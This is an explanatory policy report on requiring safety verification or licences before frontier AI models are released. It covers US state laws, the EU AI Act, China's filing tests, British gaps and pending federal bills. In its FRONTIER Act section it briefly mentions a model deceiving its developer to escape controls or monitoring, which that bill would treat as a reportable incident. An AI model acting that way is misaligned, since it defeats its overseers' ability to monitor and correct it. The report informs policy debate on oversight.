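# Requiring safety verification and licences before AI systems are released

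## What does it mean to require proof of safety before release?

Pre-deployment verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone besides the developer checks that a system meets stated safety requirements before its release. Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them. The strictest form of the requirement is a licence, an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority can later suspend or withdraw it.

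Many countries forbid a company to sell a new medicine, carry passengers in a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor without government permission. The United States has debated since 2023 whether frontier AI models should require it too. In August 2026, testing there was still voluntary. Sexton (2026) pointed out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that developers could submit a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and could withdraw at any time.

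### The ladder of requirements

"Proof of safety" covers a range of legal duties, from sending a letter to a government office to holding a permit that a regulator can revoke. They differ mainly in who has to prove what and what happens when the regulator misses a deadline or does nothing.

| Requirement | What the developer must do | Who must prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
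| Notification | Tell the government that a model exists or is coming | The government must find a danger, and a power to act on it elsewhere in the law | Release goes ahead |
| Published disclosure | Publish a safety plan and test results, and follow the plan | The government must show that the developer misreported or broke the plan | Release goes ahead |
| Outside audit | Let an independent body check the plan, the controls or the model | The auditor reports, but the government must still make the case against the developer | Release goes ahead |
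| Filing of safety evidence | Give the regulator evidence before release | The developer must produce evidence, and the regulator must show that it falls short | Release goes ahead, often after a waiting period |
| Approval | Obtain a favourable decision on a particular model | The developer must persuade the regulator | Release waits |
| Licence | Obtain permission and keep meeting its conditions | The developer must persuade the regulator at the start; the regulator must usually justify a later suspension | A first release waits; a licence already in force continues |

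President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an American precedent for notification by introducing reporting requirements for next-generation models and computing clusters (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Such reports help officials decide what to examine but give them no grounds to block a release.

Disclosure adds a public promise that outsiders can check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, require developers to disclose their basic precautions against catastrophic harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The weakness is that developers write these disclosures themselves. OpenAI proposed a similar federal duty in June 2026, and Khan (2026), in a commentary titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observed that the company would write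 the safety framework, write the report on it and choose what to redact. The annual audit in OpenAI's plan would test whether the company followed its own framework, but would not review the redactions. Audits also generally carry no power to stop a release. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft, relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency that power, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted.

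The default outcome matters most where a regulator receives evidence before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model, and if it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Congress would therefore weaken OpenAI's proposed rule by underfunding CAISI. If release required approval, the same underfunding would delay every new model, and developers would become the strongest lobbyists for the evaluator's funding.

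Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a burden of production (putting evidence forward) and a burden of persuasion (convincing whoever decides). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) assigns them to different parties. Developers would have to test their models, publish risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. An agency could then seek fines or a ban on further deployments if it identified one of four violations:

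- the required documents or evaluations are missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

One optional limit on the agency would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, and another would require it to sue for every remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the framework is based on the Federal Aviation Administration. The resemblance is only partial, because an airliner cannot fly without a certificate, whereas Anthropic's framework allows an AI model to be released unless the agency intervenes.

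Proposals also differ on what must be proved. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill, describes a ban on deploying very large models unless they comply with an Energy Department evaluation programme, which is easier to show than safety. In September 2026 senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Sexton wants an evaluator to judge whether the model is safe to release. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that a developer should have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. A careful company could meet the "reasonable steps" test with a model that fails Marcus's.

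### What a licence covers, and when it applies

A licence can cover a model, the company that develops it, or a particular use. Licensing a model works well when approval depends on tests, because testers need a specific system to examine. It works less well for products that change every few weeks, which is why OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Licensing a developer focuses on the company's procedures and carries a heavier sanction. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham thought a company would have an incentive to behave well if an agency could put it out of business.

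At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Mazie Hirono replied that one tool can write a joke and also help with election fraud, so a rule about uses gives little guidance on the tool. Montgomery's approach works for a hospital or a bank, which has a regulator and a reason to comply. It does much less about weapons, because a use licence binds only those who apply for one.

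A separate problem is when to require a licence. Smith divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and shows how a licence could apply to each. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A licence for deployment alone would miss earlier dangers. In Smith's example, a rival state steals a model from a poorly secured computing cluster before anyone has applied to release it.

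A developer may run a model inside the company after training it and before releasing it. OpenAI wants periodic outside assessments to cover highly capable internal deployments, and Anthropic would include internal models in its risk reports if they are substantially riskier than the public ones. Neither company proposes requiring permission before internal use. Choosing when to require permission involves a trade-off. A training licence has to be based on security, the developer's procedures and the planned amount of computing, because there is no model to test yet. The evidence is far better at release, but a theft or an internal accident may already have happened by then.

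### Control before the event and liability after it

The main alternative to checking in advance is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the harm they cause. The standard economic comparison comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society is best served by the level of care that minimises

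*x + p(x) · h*.

A company facing only liability does a different sum. Victims sue with probability *q*, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, an accident would cost $500 billion, and the chance of a lawsuit is 80%. The developer will take only as much care as a $40 billion accident would justify, though the real cost is more than ten times that. It would be no more careful about a $10 trillion disaster, because it can't lose more than its assets.

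Regulation has a different flaw in the model. The regulator does not know how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard, suited to the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Shavell shows that regulation does better when lawsuits are unlikely enough, when assets are small enough relative to the harm, or when companies pose similar risks. Its advantage grows where companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) adds administrative cost to the comparison and concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints.

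Most of these conditions favour regulating frontier models in advance, at least for the worst harms. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and victims may struggle to trace an attack to the model that helped the attacker. A court also cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Liability is usually cheaper to administer because courts examine conduct only after harm, but this advantage is small when there are, by Khan's count, roughly five frontier laboratories.

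The strongest consideration on the other side is that companies know more than regulators. Smith stresses that expertise in machine learning is found in companies and universities, and a regulator that understands less than the firms may set a poor standard. But liability has an advantage in Shavell's model because companies know their own risks, and Smith also reports that leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training and deployment. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much a given precaution reduces the chance of an accident, which is a generous assumption for frontier AI.

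In most cases, Shavell prefers to combine regulation with liability. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would otherwise need to be, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to take more care than it requires. But when a company's assets or its chance of being sued are low enough, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard. This suggests relying on lawsuits for harms a developer could pay for and on advance control for harms it could not.

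Combining the two leaves open whether a company that met the standard should still face lawsuits. Anthropic's framework would give no immunity for compliance, and OpenAI rejects blanket safe harbours. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for some protection. Courts make mistakes, and the resulting uncertainty deters useful activity. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that uncertainty. They argue that compliance should rule out liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Their argument depends on the standards being informative about risk. If the tests were weak, a safe harbour would remove the lawsuits and leave little other protection against harm.

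### From the 2023 hearing to the return of licensing

Licensing had industry support when it entered American AI politics. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman told Senator Hirono that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and that existing models did not need it.

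The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a one-page framework later that year. Under the text published by Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules would guard its staff against capture by industry. The senators paired licensing with liability, including private lawsuits. Congress did not enact the framework.

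California came closer to a binding law with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut down models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). On the ladder above, this was a filing duty backed by liability, well short of a licence. In August, Wiener weakened the bill on industry advice, dropping a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury (Bustamante). The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Sixteen months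 after Altman's testimony, OpenAI was among the bill's opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by cost and size, when smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic functions of large models. He agreed with acting early, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, but disagreed about which systems to cover.

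Legislators settled for weaker requirements in 2025. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May, he asked this time for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, and the RAISE Act both became law as disclosure statutes. According to CSIS, both bills at some stage required the use of outside evaluators, but lost that requirement before they were signed. SB 1047's shutdown requirement did not reappear in any of the newer state bills. The versions that passed largely required what leading developers already did.

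Anthropic's Mythos model reopened the question in April 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme. Also in June, the government used an export control directive to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, later described the administration's practice as a de facto licensing system. Anthropic, which had backed the disclosure laws, now held that transparency alone was no longer enough and that government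 should be able to block dangerous deployments.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to go beyond voluntary commitments. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, both inside and outside the company. The letter does not mention licences.

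## What must developers do before release now, and what would the pending bills add?

No American, European or British statute in force at the end of 2026 requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires companies to complete a filing before they open a chatbot to the public, but the tests for the filing mostly check for offensive or illegal answers. In November and December, members of Congress published bills that would go further, and one would require approval for each model.

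| Regime | Status, December 2026 | What the developer provides | When | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 | Published safety framework and disclosures; incident reports to the state | In California, model report by release day | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Notice of very large models; safety report under a voluntary code | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; report around release | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can restrict a model afterwards |
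| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Conformity assessment | Before sale | An outside body for some products |
| China, public generative AI | In force | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch | Cyberspace Administration |
| S. 2938 | Pending in the Senate | Materials for an Energy Department evaluation | Before release | Release is unlawful without taking part |
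| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In House committees | Framework, model report, outside assessments | Model report by release day; assessments at least every six months | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Access for government evaluators | Before internal use and release | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | An application for approval | Before release | New Commerce Department regulator |

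### The state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework explains how they decide that a capability is dangerous, test for it, protect their models from theft and make release decisions. They must also publish a report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and describing any role outside evaluators played.

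Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must send it a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office cannot block a release. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes nothing, makes false statements or fails to follow its own framework. A developer that openly describes weak precautions and then follows them has probably complied.

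New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and large developers to file a statement of ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups Illinois with New York and California because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

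On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills that could add to the state's requirements. One of them, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Other bills concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Newsweek also reports that the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, could override some of these proposals because it would bar states from regulating model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft.

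### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

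The duty to submit a safety report before release comes from a code of practice, not from the Act itself. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more working days if it has an interim version of the report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has far more power than any Californian office but can use it only once a model is on the market, so the European rules belong on the "filing of safety evidence" rung of the ladder.

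The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring permission. They apply to AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, the provider does this check itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already needed outside certification. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model will need a conformity assessment for the tool, but the model itself does not need one merely because it is powerful.

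### China

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that are open to the public and able to influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results to the provincial branch of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The branch then passes them to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed this process goes through a simpler registration. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

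A national standard sets out the tests in unusual detail:

- The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95%.
- A third bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including ones on sensitive subjects such as politics and religion. In a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5%.

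The third test discourages providers from passing the second by making a model refuse everything. No American or European law on frontier models has numerical pass marks like these, which make it easy for a company to know whether it has passed. But they measure catastrophic risk poorly. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy, and a model could be excellent at finding software vulnerabilities and still pass. The 90% mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks but would be far too many for working instructions to make a weapon.

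### The first federal bills

S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that even Dario Amodei wanted developers to disclose their testing methods before release. The bill would go further by requiring developers to hand over their code, their training data and the model itself on request, and barring them from deploying the model if they did not. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the model.

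The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been the main bill in the House. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

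The July text sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups below it. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model before or at release, and must report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework, and send the government a regular summary of risks from internal use. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims.

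The July bill also counts cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring as incidents. The June draft, unlike the state laws, left these cases out, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

One clause requires large developers to register with the Commerce Department. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the department cannot reject it on safety grounds.

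The government's main power to stop a model would come from a separate provision, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and a final order could be renewed only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls the result "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". That seems right, because the secretary would have to show that a model is dangerous, while the developer would never have to show that it is safe.

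### How independent verification organisations would work

The most original part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 bill text) is its plan for private verifiers. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the verifiers and have 180 days after enactment to write the rules.

An applicant would submit a plan describing the tests and measures it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would order and check corrective action, and its staff's technical qualifications. To grant a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on the decision.

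Very large developers would then have to hire one of the licensed organisations. The organisation could see unredacted documents, question staff and examine systems, and it would review internal use as well as release. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

Suppose an organisation delivers a critical report on 1 March. By 15 March the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the problems. The organisation then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the government a further report containing that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the organisation must file a supplementary report within seven days.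 If the organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

This timetable is not tied to model releases. A developer could release a new model in April, two months before its next scheduled assessment, without asking the organisation for an opinion on it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but the developer would not have to wait for the result. An unfavourable opinion would not prevent a release either. The bill requires the developer to describe its corrective action, but leaves the question of when such action is compulsory to later regulations.

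The standard is also looser than it first appears. The organisation judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring society $100 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so on a straightforward reading the model passes. The test therefore allows more danger from more valuable models. Weighing benefits against risks makes sense for ordinary products, but for these models it requires probabilities that nobody can yet estimate with much confidence, and the people who would bear the damage may not be the ones who get the benefits.

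The arguments for and against private verifiers are mainly about competition. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this model, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations and letting them improve their methods, whereas a statute would fix a single testing method in law. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its work failed in practice. That flexibility is an advantage because AI tests go out of date within months. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than a government office can.

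The organisations might compete for customers by being lenient, because developers choose which one to hire and a company planning a launch has a reason to prefer an easy examiner. To guard against this, the bill would require the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and would allow the under secretary to order a new assessment to check an organisation's findings. An organisation would also lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

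These defences depend on a government office that can tell when a verifier is wrong. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists what the office would have to do: write the rules, grant the licences, review every incident report from developers, revise the thresholds and advise on emergency orders. The bill lets the office charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the register. If the office had few technical staff, it would have to rely on the verifiers' judgement for most things.

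Liability would not fill the gap, because the bill makes licensed organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is defensible, since few firms would examine frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But under the bill, the worst penalty for a merely careless verifier would be losing its licence.

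The duty might also start late. Developers get a year to hire an organisation, counted from the day the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. Even if the rules were issued on time and a licence followed immediately, the deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment. The bill sets no date for the first licence, so a shortage of qualified applicants would postpone the requirement indefinitely.

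### The bills of November and December

The proposals became much stricter after the midterm elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones: Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

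They would also leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the summary from Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state AI laws. Dropping this preemption makes political support harder to secure. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations and, according to Hashim and colleagues, has no binding federal safety standards.

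The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. Maloy argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so details may change.

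The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

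Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, as in FRONTIER, but under MONITOR they would inform a decision that the developer must wait for.

Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest of the three bills, though the ranking depends on the criterion. SAFE regulates more of a company's internal operations, sets binding standards and does not leave testing to firms that developers hire. MONITOR has the stricter default, because a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer can release a model that meets the standards unless the secretary intervenes.

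Most duties under SAFE would begin only 18 months after the bill passed, although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most duties would start in December 2028. New regulators normally need a long lead time to hire people and write rules, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly.

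None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Schiff introduced MONITOR only one month before that date. The drafts are best understood as opening positions for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

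The administration has already acted without waiting for Congress. It imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, as the Center for American Progress notes. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so companies may have these auditors before Congress votes on whether to require them.

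### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has no law on frontier models, but its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, is one of the world's leading centres for testing AI. It evaluates models that developers choose to share. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act if it judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees.

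The committee identified ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and use before release;
5. no evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models;
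9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Filling all ten gaps would give Britain most of what the American bills propose. The committee expected this to take more than one law. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

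On the first weekend of December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and likened this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, compared with £80 million for the AI Security Institute.

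The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation to require independent testing. He argued that a British law could do little to restrain companies in the United States and China, and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The government prefers to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections before those negotiations finish.

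Reynolds's argument is stronger against a British approval system than against reporting duties. Having to seek approval might well lead an American company to launch elsewhere first, because Britain is a small part of its market. A company seems less likely to leave because it must report incidents or hand over a safety report, since it already does both for the EU. Britain could fill several of the ten gaps by asking for documents that developers have already written. Of the committee's proposals, the power to halt a model is most likely to keep companies away.

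### One model in four places

A hypothetical American company, Larkspur, has $8 billion in annual revenue. It has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it on 1 March 2027. Larkspur's own tests show that Heron can give skilled attackers real help in breaking into company networks. Larkspur believes its filters will block most of this help.

In California, Larkspur has already published a safety framework. Its engineers have used Heron internally since January, so the next quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services must cover any catastrophic risk from that use. On the morning of 1 March, Larkspur releases the model and publishes a report that includes a summary of the hacking tests. No state official has to read anything first. If Larkspur has reported honestly and followed its framework, the attorney general has no obvious case, even if the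 filters turn out to be weak.

Larkspur's EU paperwork began much earlier, when it planned Heron's training. It knew then that the model would use thirty times the computing that triggers a notification, so it had to notify the Commission within two weeks. As a signatory of the code of practice, it also gives the AI Office a full report on Heron, including the evidence for its claim that the filters work, by 1 March, the day European customers get access. If the AI Office finds the evidence unconvincing in April, the Commission can run its own tests and require Larkspur to restrict the model, but attackers may have had it for weeks by then.

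Suppose Larkspur also wants to offer a public chatbot in Shanghai, though the leading American developers do not sell theirs in China. Heron passes two of the tests, giving acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 sampled questions and refusing 290 of the 300 questions that it should refuse. But it fails a third because it refuses 20 of the 300 questions that it should answer, and the limit is 15. Larkspur adjusts the model, repeats the tests, submits the file to the Shanghai branch of the Cyberspace Administration and waits for a decision, which often takes months. The tests and review may barely cover Heron's hacking ability.

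If the MONITOR Act were in force, Heron's release would depend on the hacking tests. Larkspur would have to persuade the regulator that Heron was fit for release with those filters, and a verification organisation would check its claims. If this work was unfinished on 1 March, the launch would have to wait. But Larkspur's engineers have been using Heron since January, and an approval requirement that applies only to release would not have stopped them. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have come in before that internal use began.

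## Does a government have the legal power to hold back a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release one. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The order's legal basis was doubtful, and the department withdrew it after 18 days. Congress could give a licensing system a much stronger legal basis, but the Constitution would still limit how the system could be designed, particularly if courts treated the release of a model as speech.

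### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Some officials had earlier compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order was much weaker. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Under section 3(c), nothing in this scheme authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,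 or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause stopped officials only from using the order itself to create a licence. Another clause preserved every power that agencies already held under other laws.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had already released Fable.

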